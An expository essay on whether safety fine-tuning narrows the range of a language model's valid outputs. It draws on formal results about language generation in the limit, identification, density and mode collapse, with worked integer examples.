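# Whether safety fine-tuning trades output breadth for validity

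## What validity, breadth and safety fine-tuning mean

A language model is a program that takes a text prompt and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It produces an answer by sampling from those probabilities. Most prompts have many acceptable answers. If a user asks "How can I get rid of the mice in my kitchen?", a model might suggest sealing the gap where the pipes come in, setting snap traps along the wall, or keeping the cereal in tins, and hundreds of variations on these would also be acceptable. "Mice die if they touch table salt" would be unacceptable because it is false, and so would "leave an open saucer of rat poison on the floor", because it endangers any toddler or dog in the house.

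Validity means producing only acceptable answers, and breadth means being able to produce much of the acceptable range. A model can have one without the other. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme case of a model whose only output is "I am a language model", which makes it useless even though it never errs. A model that answered every question about mice with the same true sentence about snap traps would also be valid but have almost no breadth.

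Theorists treat validity and breadth as properties of sets. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a language as any set of strings, and the target language, K, as the set of all acceptable outputs. The generator does not know K and sees only examples from it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed a tension between validity and breadth in their algorithm. At first it generates too widely and produces strings outside K, which they likened to hallucination (plausible but false output). Later it keeps shrinking its range to stay inside K, and may end up in a narrow part of it. Theorists are still working on how much of that shrinkage is avoidable. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) mainly studies how broadly an algorithm can generate while guaranteeing eventual validity. Chatbots also give less varied answers after the training that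 makes them polite and safe, though this may not be the same phenomenon.

### From base model to assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Drawing a continuation one token at a time is called sampling, and sampling again from the same prompt usually produces different text.

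Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to prompts. Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict those judgements as a score, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs of answers. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a fully open model. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of base training and about 9 days of post-training.

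Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training meant to stop harmful outputs. It uses the same methods as the rest of post-training, with different examples and rewards. For years it mainly taught models to refuse, with replies such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trained its models to sort prompts into those to answer in full and those to decline, and how rewording a prompt could change the result. Its o3 model gave full technical details when asked about igniting pyrotechnics from a distance, but flatly refused a reworded request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on whether the answer was safe instead of whether the prompt was. This newer method, called safe-completion, teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer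 that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

A base model can already refuse requests before any post-training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, given prompts laid out as a dialogue, refused about 56% of the unsafe ones and 5.5% of safe ones worded to resemble them. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the last part of base training, which may explain some of these refusals. Whatever the cause, comparing base and post-trained models measures only what post-training added and leaves out the refusing that the base model already did.

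### Three senses of "invalid"

The saucer of poison would probably kill the mice, and the advice is clear, but a developer would still want the model never to give it. The claim about table salt is harmless enough but false. "You should do something about the mice" is true and harmless but unhelpful. People call all three outputs bad, and a discussion of validity can shift from one sense of "bad" to another without anyone noticing.

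For Kalavasis and colleagues, K captures the "facts" of the world, and anything outside it is a hallucination. In safety fine-tuning, a policy sets the boundary of K, and the policy can change. OpenAI's earlier rule on illicit behaviour had the model refuse prompts that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The rule that Yuan and colleagues describe depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so it now permits a broad overview of how car thieves work. This changed K even though the facts about car theft stayed the same. Validity can also mean quality, which comes in degrees. The mathematics works with any of these senses provided that every string is either in K or out of it, so anyone who wants to count poor answers as invalid has to choose a cut-off.

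Training tends to blend the senses even where the graders keep them apart. In safe-completion training one model scores each answer for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

An answer that clearly breaks the policy has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A perfectly safe answer with helpfulness 0.3 gets the same reward as a perfectly helpful answer with safety 0.3, so if a model trained on this reward stops giving some answer, we cannot tell from the reward alone whether the answer was unsafe or just unhelpful. For evaluation, Yuan and colleagues separate the two by averaging helpfulness only over answers that the grader has marked safe.

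The choice of K matters most for refusals. "I can't help with that", in reply to the question about mice, is neither false nor harmful. If K excludes only falsehood and harm, a model that refuses everything is perfectly valid, and is in effect the same as the model that only outputs "I am a language model". If K also excludes useless answers, the refusal is an error.

### Three ways to count breadth

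Breadth is equally hard to define. The most basic measure is the model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives nonzero probability. Kalavasis and colleagues use a strict version, under which a generator has breadth only if the probability that its support contains every unseen string of K tends to one as its training sample grows.

Density is a more forgiving count, the share of K that a generator ever outputs. When K is infinite, "share" needs a definition, and Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, use two. One puts the strings of K in order, say by importance, as w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. If O is the set of strings the generator ever produces, its lower density is

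$$\underline{d}(O,K) = \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{|O \cap \{w_1,\dots,w_n\}|}{n},$$

which is roughly the worst share of the first n strings that it covers once n is large. The other definition looks inside regions of related strings and takes the worst share found in any sufficiently large region. These can differ as much as two fractions can. Take all the natural numbers and delete a short run after each power of two: the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k, for every k. The deleted runs grow longer without limit, so some large regions are completely empty and the regional density is 0. They also become a vanishing fraction of everything before them, so the density along the ordering is 1.

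Output diversity measures how much sampled answers to the same prompt differ. Unlike support and density, it depends on how often each output appears. The simplest of its many measures is the chance that two independent draws give different answers.

A small example shows how much the counts can differ. Suppose the question about mice has exactly twelve acceptable answers: four about traps, four about sealing holes and four about storing food. Three models give only these answers, so all three are perfectly valid. Model A gives one of the trap answers 94.5% of the time and each of the other eleven 0.5% of the time. Model B divides its probability equally among the eight answers about traps and holes. Model C divides its probability equally among six answers, two from each group.

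| | Support: answers possible at all | Density: share covered in the worst-covered group | Diversity: chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12 of 12 | 100% | 11% |
| Model B | 8 of 12 | 0% | 88% |
| Model C | 6 of 12 | 50% | 83% |

Each column ranks the models differently: A, B, C by support; A, C, B by density; and B, C, A by diversity. The density column is broken down by group because, with a finite list, the share of all twelve answers would only repeat the support. A user who asked model A the question a hundred times would see, on average, about five of the twelve answers, and could easily conclude that training had removed the rest. But the model can still produce each of the missing answers, with a probability of 1 in 200 each time it is asked.

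### Where "mode collapse" came from

Lost breadth is usually called mode collapse, a term from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A mode is a peak of the data distribution, or loosely one kind of thing in the data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs as a way of generating images and other data. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the generator could map too many different noise inputs to the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, a generator might produce many pictures that are different views of the same dog.

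Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, measured the loss of breadth in two ways. They built a dataset with 1,000 modes, one for every combination of three handwritten digits, and recorded how many modes a generator produced and how far its probabilities were from those of the data. With a small discriminator, standard training reached about 31 modes, and their improved method reached about 327. With a larger discriminator, a weak version of the method produced fewer modes than standard training (524 against 628), but its probabilities were slightly closer to the data. These differences are within the margin of error, but the two measures could in principle move in opposite directions. Metz and colleagues also observed that dropping modes generally improves how samples look to human judges, because a generator that keeps to the most common modes produces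 more typical pictures.

The term "mode collapse" reached language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the AI safety company Conjecture about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the model repeatedly replied that there was no one answer to the question, often with over 99% confidence in each token. When asked for a random integer up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model spread its probability fairly evenly. The post originally attributed this behaviour to RLHF, but a later correction said the model had not been trained with RLHF. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the effect stronger in this model, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning, than in RLHF models.

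The meaning of "mode collapse" had also shifted. The follow-up treats it as a rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy, or spread, of its output probabilities. *Generative AI mode collapse* applies the term to almost any loss of creativity after post-training, including the sameness of AI prose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines it more exactly, as a model's outputs resembling one another more than the target's outputs do. Some fine-tuned models have the opposite problem and vary too much. For Kalavasis and colleagues, a generator has collapsed if it fails to cover K, even if it misses only one unseen string. Conjecture looked at the probabilities behind text-davinci-002's stock replies and found that reasonable alternatives were mostly still among the most likely tokens, but with probabilities near zero. Diversity had collapsed severely,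 though perhaps without any loss of support.

### The question

Does training that removes invalid outputs also remove valid ones, and if so, is that loss unavoidable? We can answer the first question by measurement, but the second requires a proof.

If a base model gives bad answers 20% of the time and safety fine-tuning brings that to zero, the total probability of good answers rises from 80% to 100%, because probabilities sum to one. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the breadth of good answers only by changing how probability is spread among them. A drop in the variety of all answers isn't enough to show such a loss, because the bad answers contributed some of that variety.

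A filter can also remove invalid answers without reducing breadth, by discarding every invalid draw and sampling again until a valid one appears. In the 20% case, each valid answer becomes 1.25 times as likely as before. The valid answers keep the same proportions to one another, so breadth within K doesn't change in any of the three senses. If a trade-off is forced, something other than the removal itself must force it. The most obvious possible cause is incomplete knowledge of K, since building the filter requires knowing exactly what K contains. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a broad class of generators, learning K from valid examples alone, cannot in most cases be both valid and complete. A developer with human graders and a written policy knows more about K than those generators do, but still less than the filter requires.

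## Why a generator cannot always be valid and cover everything

Kleinberg and Mullainathan set up language generation as a game between an algorithm and an adversary. Both are given a list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃, …, which may be infinite, and each language contains infinitely many strings. The adversary secretly picks one language as the target, K, and reveals its strings one at a time. It can use any order and repeat strings, but it must eventually reveal every string of K. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string. It wins if, from some step onwards, every string it outputs belongs to K and hasn't yet appeared among the examples. For a chatbot, each candidate language would be one possible set of acceptable answers, and the examples would be acceptable answers that people have written.

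The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to L₇, for example, but not whether it belongs to K, because it isn't told which candidate is K. It also gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. The definition requires only that the errors stop at some point, with no deadline, so the algorithm never gets confirmation that it has made its last error.

The strings can just as well be numbers, which makes examples easier to follow. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, use a list in which one candidate is ℤ, the set of all integers, and the others are

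$$L_i = \{-i,\, -i+1,\, -i+2,\, \dots\}, \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

So L₀ is 0, 1, 2 and upwards, and L₅ starts at −5. (Charikar and Pabbaraju also include candidates that start above zero, but their argument doesn't need them.)

Every candidate here contains all the positive integers, so an algorithm that only outputs new positive integers is valid from the first step. It risks errors when it tries to cover more. Suppose the smallest number shown so far is −5. Then −6 is an error if K is L₅, but valid if K is L₆, L₁₀₀ or ℤ. Waiting may not reveal whether −6 is valid, because if K is L₅, the adversary will never show −6 but will never rule it out either.

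| Numbers the generator can output | If K is L₅ | If K is ℤ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and upwards | Valid, but never outputs −5 to −1 | Valid, but never outputs a negative number |
| The smallest number seen and upwards | Valid, and complete once −5 has appeared | Valid, but always misses infinitely many numbers |
| Ten below the smallest number seen and upwards | Keeps making errors | Valid, but always misses infinitely many numbers |
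| All integers | Keeps making errors | Valid and complete |

None of these strategies is valid and complete in both columns. To be both, a strategy would have to stop at −5 in one case and include every negative number in the other, so it would in effect have to work out which language K is.

### Naming the language

Mark Gold studied that problem, called identification, in 1967. The adversary behaves as before, but after each example the algorithm outputs a candidate, and it succeeds if from some step onwards that candidate is always K. Gold proved that no algorithm can do this for every list. None can do it even when the candidates are the regular languages, which are the sets of strings a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

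On the integer list, the adversary can defeat any identification algorithm. It shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the algorithm guesses L₀. If the algorithm never does, K is L₀ and the algorithm loses. Once the algorithm guesses L₀, the adversary shows −1 and continues with larger numbers until the algorithm guesses L₁, then shows −2, and so on. If the algorithm never makes the next guess at some later stage, it loses in the same way. Otherwise, the adversary eventually shows every integer, so K is ℤ and the algorithm has made infinitely many wrong guesses. The adversary can plan the whole sequence in advance by working out how the algorithm will respond.

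In 1980 Dana Angluin characterised the lists on which identification is possible. Each language L on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of strings T such that

$$T \subseteq L, \quad \text{and no candidate } L' \text{ satisfies } T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

If an algorithm guesses L when K is a smaller language inside L, no example will ever contradict the guess. Once all of T has appeared, K can't be a smaller language inside L. Angluin also required a procedure that can list each tell-tale, because an algorithm can't use a tell-tale it can't find.

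In the integer list, L₅ has the tell-tale {−5}, since any candidate that contains −5 contains all of L₅. But ℤ has no tell-tale, because every finite set of integers is contained in some L_m, which is smaller than ℤ. If the set has negative members, −m is the smallest of them; otherwise m is 0. So no finite number of examples can distinguish ℤ from every smaller candidate. This makes the list non-identifiable, since a list is identifiable only if every language in it has a tell-tale.

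Every finite list is identifiable, so the impossibility results apply only to infinite lists. Even with a finite list, though, there may be no fixed number of examples that guarantees identification. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the case of two candidates, all strings and all even-length strings. The adversary can show any number of even-length strings before showing an odd-length one. Generating valid strings is easier, because a fixed number of examples, which depends only on the list, is always enough.

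### How an algorithm can stay valid anyway

An algorithm doesn't have to identify K to generate from it. On the integer list, the candidates that contain every example so far always share infinitely many strings, and any of these is safe to output. But some other lists have no such safe strings. Suppose each candidate is an infinite, increasing, evenly spaced sequence of integers, plus a finite set of stray numbers. For any new number j that the algorithm might output, there is a candidate whose strays are the examples so far and whose sequence is every integer above j. This candidate contains every example but leaves out j, so no new output is certain to be valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan nevertheless proved that an algorithm can win the game on this list and on every other countable list (one whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

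A simple approach would be to take the candidates in order and generate from each one until an example contradicts it. This fails whenever a larger language comes before K. If ℤ is first on the list and K is L₅, no example will ever contradict ℤ, and the algorithm will go on producing numbers below −5. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this by preferring smaller languages. At step t it does the following:

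1. It takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples.
2. From the remaining candidates, it keeps a language only if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it. These are the critical languages, and they form a descending chain in which each contains the next.
3. It outputs the first new string from the last language in the chain.

K always passes the first step once the algorithm has reached it on the list. An earlier candidate can keep K out of the chain only if it lacks some string of K. The adversary must eventually show that string, and the algorithm then discards the candidate. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so K eventually enters the chain and stays there. Every later language in the chain is a subset of K, so the algorithm can output valid strings from the last one without knowing where K is in the chain.

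The second step compares infinite languages, which an algorithm can't always do directly. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead compare only the first m strings and increase m as needed. They also extend the result to a game in which the algorithm must complete prompts that the adversary supplies, as long as every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of every prompt.

Suppose the integer list is ℤ, L₀, L₁, L₂, …, that K is ℤ, and that the first four examples are 0, −1, 1 and −2. The algorithm considers ℤ, L₀, L₁ and L₂, and discards L₀ and L₁ because they lack −2. The chain is then ℤ followed by L₂, so the algorithm generates from L₂. If the next example is 2, the algorithm also considers L₃, which is consistent but stays out of the chain because L₂ doesn't contain it. The algorithm then outputs 3 rather than −3, although both are valid. When the adversary shows −3, L₃ replaces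 L₂ at the end of the chain, but the algorithm still can't output −4, and this repeats forever. If K were L₅, the last language in the chain would be L₅ soon after −5 appeared, and the algorithm could generate from all of K. So on this list it loses breadth only for ℤ, the one language without a tell-tale.

The algorithm's range grows with the examples on the integer list, but on other lists it can become ever thinner. Suppose the first candidate is the set of all positive integers, and the kth one after it contains the numbers from 1 to k and all positive multiples of 2ᵏ. K is the set of all positive integers, and the adversary shows 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. Once it has shown the numbers up to 10, the only new numbers at the end of the chain are multiples of 1,024, and once it has reached 20, they are multiples of 1,048,576. Every output is valid, but the share of K that the algorithm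 can generate approaches zero.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing to how people learn the dialect of a new community. Newcomers first use the dialect too adventurously, then match it fairly well, and grow more conservative over the years. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every valid generator has to narrow in this way.

### The theorem on exact breadth

Kalavasis and colleagues answered this question for a broad class of generators. In their main setting, random sampling replaces the adversary. The training set Sₙ consists of n strings drawn independently from a distribution whose support is K. Training on it produces a generator Gₙ, which is itself a distribution over strings, with support supp(Gₙ). Validity, which they call consistency, requires that

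$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n\big] \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

where K ∖ Sₙ is the part of K that the training set doesn't contain. Their strict version of breadth reverses the inclusion:

$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n\big] \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

Both conditions must hold whichever candidate is K and whatever distribution the examples come from. A generator that meets them has exact breadth, meaning that its support eventually matches the unseen part of K. A single invalid string counts as a failure, just as an omission does, even if its probability is one in a trillion.

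Kalavasis and colleagues proved that exact breadth is impossible on every list that isn't identifiable, if some procedure can decide whether a given string is in the generator's support. Exact breadth is possible on identifiable lists. The same results hold in the original game with an adversary.

The proof supposes that a generator with exact breadth exists for a non-identifiable list and uses it to identify K. The argument is simplest in the game with the adversary:

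1. Train the generator on the examples so far.
2. Take the first t strings in a fixed ordering of all possible strings. For each one, ask whether it is in the generator's support or among the examples, and write down "yes" or "no".
3. Name the first candidate on the list that agrees with all t answers.
4. Repeat with the next example and a larger t.

After some point the generator's support, together with the examples, is exactly K, so every answer correctly states whether the string belongs to K. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before K on the list, and each differs from K on at least one string, so once t is large enough, the strings checked rule out all of them. From then on the procedure always outputs K. But no procedure can identify K on a non-identifiable list, so the generator can't exist.

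If K is L₅ in the integer list, the decisive answer is the "no" for −6. Only the test of membership in the generator's support can supply it. Examples from K cannot, and neither can more samples from the generator, because these are just more valid strings, which Kalavasis and colleagues stress do not make identification possible. The last two steps of the proof use Gold's older result that any countable list is identifiable from labelled examples of both valid and invalid strings. Gold's result is also why negative examples make exact breadth possible.

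The proviso about deciding membership matters because a generator could be any program. A program may run for an arbitrarily long time before printing a given string, and no general procedure can tell whether it ever will (this is a version of the halting problem). Language models don't raise this difficulty, because they compute each token in a finite time. To test a string of tokens w₁, …, wₙ, we can run the model on each successive prefix and multiply the probabilities:

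$$p(w_1)\cdot p(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdots p(w_n \mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1}).$$

The string is in the support exactly when the product is above zero. The same test works if the developer's sampling rule cuts off unlikely tokens, or if the model can call other programs such as a code interpreter, as long as each step finishes. The theorem requires only that this test exist, even if nobody runs it.

### How quickly the errors disappear

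Kalavasis and colleagues also worked out how fast the chance of failure falls as the training set grows. They say that a generator achieves the rate e⁻ⁿ if its chance of failure after n examples is at most

$$C e^{-cn},$$

where C and c are positive constants that may depend on K and on the distribution of the examples.

A generator that only has to be valid can achieve this rate on every countable list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does so without modification, and no algorithm can do better except on trivial lists. If the generator must also have breadth, an identifiable list allows almost the same rate, with n in the exponent replaced by any function that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n. On a non-identifiable list, no rate is achievable, because for every generator that satisfies the membership proviso, there is some K and some distribution for which the chance of failure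 does not tend to zero.

If K is L₅, the generator that outputs the smallest number seen and everything above it reaches full coverage once −5 appears in the training set. If −5 has probability p, the chance of not having seen it after n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 500 examples, that chance is about 0.7% if p = 1% and about 95% if p = 0.01%. It falls exponentially in both cases, so an exponential rate alone gives little idea of how many examples a generator needs, and the number can be very large when some strings are rare. If K is ℤ, this generator never reaches full coverage, however many examples it sees.

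The trade-off persists even when examples are drawn at random instead of being ordered by an adversary to cause confusion. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, on any non-identifiable list, for every identification algorithm there is some K and some distribution for which it guesses wrongly infinitely often with probability at least one third. Independent random examples are ultimately no more informative than the adversary's, because they too are all valid strings.

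### Looser definitions of coverage

Exact breadth is so strict that a generator might fall short of it and still be broad in the ordinary sense. Charikar and Pabbaraju, working independently, proposed a looser standard called exhaustive generation. Suppose the examples stop at some step and the generator then runs on its own forever. It may output only finitely many invalid strings during this run, and its outputs, together with the examples and everything it produced earlier, must cover all of K. Exhaustive generation requires that, from some step onwards, both conditions would hold whenever the examples stopped.

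Even this is impossible on the integer list, and the proof requires no assumption about deciding membership. The adversary uses nearly the same strategy as before. It shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator, if left to run, would output only finitely many numbers below 0. The generator must reach such a point because K might be L₀. The adversary then shows −1 and larger numbers until the generator, if left to run, would output only finitely many numbers below −1. It repeats this for −2, −3 and so on, so it eventually shows every integer, and K is ℤ.

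At the end of each stage, the generator's future run would include only finitely many of the numbers below the current limit. The examples and earlier outputs are also finite, so all three together leave out infinitely many negative integers. This happens at every stage, so there is no step after which the generator always covers ℤ. Charikar and Pabbaraju show that the result still holds for a randomized generator that only has to meet the two conditions with probability above one half.

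Exhaustive generation is possible on some lists that aren't identifiable. Charikar and Pabbaraju give one whose candidates are ℤ and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. ℤ again has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers leaves out some i, and the candidate without that i contains the whole finite set. But a generator can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It makes at most one error, so its outputs are eventually all valid, and together they include everything in K. Exact breadth is still impossible on this list, because the generator would have to exclude the missing integer without ever being told that it was missing.

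The two lists differ in how much the smaller candidates leave out. L₅ lacks infinitely many strings of ℤ, whereas the set of all integers except 5 lacks only one. Charikar and Pabbaraju made this difference precise with the weak Angluin condition. It requires every language L on the list to have a finite subset T such that any smaller candidate inside L that contains T lacks only finitely many strings of L. They proved that exhaustive generation is possible exactly when the list meets this condition.

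Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, independently found the same condition while studying approximate breadth, which requires the generator to be valid but lets it miss finitely many strings of K. They showed that approximate breadth is possible if and only if the list meets the weak Angluin condition. They also showed that the earlier theorem holds for any generator, without the proviso, so exact breadth is possible if and only if the list is identifiable.

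The regular languages fail even the weak Angluin condition, though they are far simpler than any human language. If a generator learns only from valid examples and has to choose among a rich, infinite set of candidates, it can't guarantee both validity and coverage of all but finitely many strings. These results measure breadth by support and leave open how much a generator can cover if it may miss infinitely many strings. It may still be able to cover a fixed share of K, measured by density.

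### Generators that settle down

On the list where each smaller candidate lacks one integer, a generator can achieve approximate breadth if, at step t, it can output every integer except those from −t to t. It misses only finitely many strings at any given step, and once t is large enough, the excluded range contains the missing integer, so everything the generator can output is valid. But the excluded range widens at every step, so the generator never settles on a final set of outputs.

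Kalavasis and colleagues call a generator stable if its support eventually stops changing. They present this as capturing practices such as lowering the learning rate or stopping training early, which make a model change less as training goes on. The match is loose because these practices slow changes in a model's probabilities, while the definition requires the support to stop changing, however many new examples arrive.

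Allowing a stable generator to miss finitely many strings makes no difference. Once its support has settled, the finite set M of strings from K that it lacks is fixed, and the adversary must eventually show every string in M. Adding the examples to the support then gives exactly K, and the membership test identifies K as before. So a stable generator that satisfies the membership proviso can have approximate breadth only on identifiable lists, where exact breadth was already possible. Kalavasis and colleagues later proved this without the proviso. The argument does not apply to the unstable generator because the set of strings it misses keeps changing, so the examples never permanently cover that set.

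Kalavasis and colleagues also considered a standard that tolerates errors as well as omissions, which they call unambiguous generation. It requires only that the support be closer to K than to any other candidate. The distance between two sets A and B is the number of strings that belong to one but not the other, written |A △ B|, so eventually

$$|\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \,\triangle\, K| \;<\; |\operatorname{supp}(G_n) \,\triangle\, L| \quad \text{for every other candidate } L.$$

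In the integer list, if K is L₅, a generator whose support is L₅ plus the invalid number −100 meets this standard because it differs from L₅ by one string, from L₄ and L₆ by two, and from every other candidate by more. But if K is ℤ, the support must include all but finitely many of the integers. Otherwise its distance from ℤ would be infinite, and so no smaller than its distance from any other candidate. The generator still has to distinguish ℤ from all the smaller candidates.

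Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no stable generator satisfying the membership proviso can generate unambiguously on a non-identifiable list. Letting the generator keep changing doesn't help. Their later paper shows that if a generator can have a property for only one language at a time, that property cannot be achieved on lists that fail Angluin's condition. Unambiguous generation is such a property, because a support can be strictly closest to only one candidate.

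## What happens when partial coverage or occasional errors are allowed

The theorems on exact and approximate breadth treat a generator as a failure if it misses infinitely many strings of K, whether it covers 99% of K or almost none of it. Density distinguishes these cases by measuring the generator's share of the first n strings of K, in a fixed order. A string counts only if the generator outputs it before the adversary shows it, because the generator can't output a string that has already been shown. Lower asymptotic density is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as n grows, and upper density is the highest. Suppose K is the set of positive integers and a generator outputs the numbers from 3ᵏ to 2·3ᵏ for every k. Its share rises to about 3/4 at the end of each run and falls to about 1/2 before the next, so its upper density is 3/4 and its lower density is 1/2. Lower density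 is the stricter measure because it reflects the share after long gaps, when it is lowest.

### Covering half of K

On some lists, the output of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has density zero in K. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) gave an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and whose output has lower density at least 1/8 in K on every countable list. Later that year, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, which is the best possible.

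No generator can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary claims strings too. On each turn, the adversary can show the first unclaimed string in the order, which gets it at least half of the first n strings for any n. It must eventually show the generator's strings as well, but it can do this too rarely to affect the result. The same limit applies when K is the only candidate and the generator knows exactly what is valid. By this measure, not knowing K doesn't lower what the generator can guarantee in the long run. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* points out that the limit rises to C/(C + 1) if the generator outputs C strings for every one it sees. With ten outputs per example, that is about 91%.

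Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, reached 1/2 by making Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm wait before it considers more candidates. The original considers one more candidate at every step, so its guess can quickly shrink to a thin subset of K. The new version considers more only after its guess has stayed the same for a waiting period, and these periods grow exponentially. Meanwhile, it outputs the first unclaimed string in its current guess. The adversary can still gain an advantage by showing a string outside that guess, which the generator had no chance to claim. But before each such loss, the generator has claimed earlier strings throughout a long waiting period. The number of these losses among the first n strings therefore grows only like log n, a vanishing share.

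The same approach works for any finite number of orderings at once, so a generator can cover half of K under each of several users' rankings of what matters. Cai and colleagues also considered an adversary that must fix its sequence in advance. Against this weaker adversary, a generator that makes random choices can guarantee coverage of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Real training data omit many valid answers, so Kleinberg and Wei also let the adversary withhold part of K forever. For any countable list of candidate languages, a generator can still eventually produce only valid strings. If the strings that the adversary shows have lower density α in K, the generator can guarantee that its output has density at least α/2 in K, which is again the best possible.

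### What one risky output buys

In the integer example, the candidates are ℤ and the sets Lᵢ, each of which starts at −i and continues upwards. Suppose K is ℤ, ordered as 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. A generator that never outputs a number below the smallest one it has seen never makes an error, but the adversary can hold its density to 1/4:

1. The adversary keeps showing the smallest unclaimed nonnegative number until the players have claimed everything from 0 to some large N. The generator has at most about half of these numbers.
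2. The adversary shows −1, −2, −3 and so on, down to −N. The generator can't claim any of them, because each one is below everything that the adversary has shown so far.
3. The generator now has about N/2 of the 2N or so integers between −N and N. The adversary repeats the process with a much larger N, so the share keeps returning to 1/4.

The generator can do better if it sometimes outputs the number just below the minimum. Suppose it answers every nonnegative number with the smallest unclaimed nonnegative number, and every negative number with the unclaimed negative number closest to zero, as long as that is above the minimum. If there is no such negative number, it risks the one just below the minimum, or outputs another nonnegative number if it has already used that one. If K is L₅, its only possible error is −6, which it outputs at most once. If K is ℤ, it outputs half of the negative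 numbers and half of the nonnegative numbers, so its density is 1/2.

The generator's guarantee depends on when it takes the risk. If it responds to every new minimum immediately with the number below it, the adversary can show −2, let the generator output −3, and then show −1. The generator then has no negative number to take unless it risks another one. The adversary continues with −5 and −4, then −8 and −7, and eventually takes two-thirds of the negative numbers, which limits the generator's density to 5/12. With the better timing, one possible error doubles the guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2.

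### One moment and the whole game

Covering half of K doesn't contradict the theorem on exact breadth, because that theorem concerns everything a generator could output at a single moment, while density counts what it outputs over the whole game. Kleinberg and Wei illustrate the difference with a list of candidates for K. One candidate is the set of all positive integers, and the kth of the others contains the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 100. An algorithm must name a candidate at each step, and from some step on it must name only subsets of K. The adversary shows 1 and then multiples of 100 until the algorithm names the first of the smaller candidates, which it must eventually do in case that candidate is K. The adversary then shows 2 and more multiples of 100 until the algorithm names the second, and so on. If K is the set of all positive integers, the algorithm keeps naming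 candidates that cover only 1% of it.

A generator that only has to output strings can avoid this. It answers each multiple of 100 with another multiple of 100, and any other number n with n + 1, or with the next suitable number if it can't use n + 1. If K is one of the smaller candidates, the generator makes only finitely many errors. If K is the set of all positive integers, the generator covers about half of it, even though the adversary's recent examples nearly always fit a language with a density of 1%.

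More generally, Kleinberg and Wei proved that an algorithm can name exactly K at infinitely many steps and still eventually name only subsets of K. On some lists, however, any algorithm that eventually names only subsets of K must also keep naming languages whose density in K approaches zero. Even the best algorithm on such a list therefore keeps moving between all of K and almost none of it, and stopping it at the wrong step would leave a very narrow generator.

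### Sparse holes

A generator can cover half of K along an ordering and still miss an entire region of related strings. The strategy that reached 1/2 on the integers has this weakness. If the adversary shows −101 down to −200, the generator responds with −1 down to −100. It outputs half of the first 200 negative integers but none from −101 to −200, and the adversary can create ever larger gaps in the same way.

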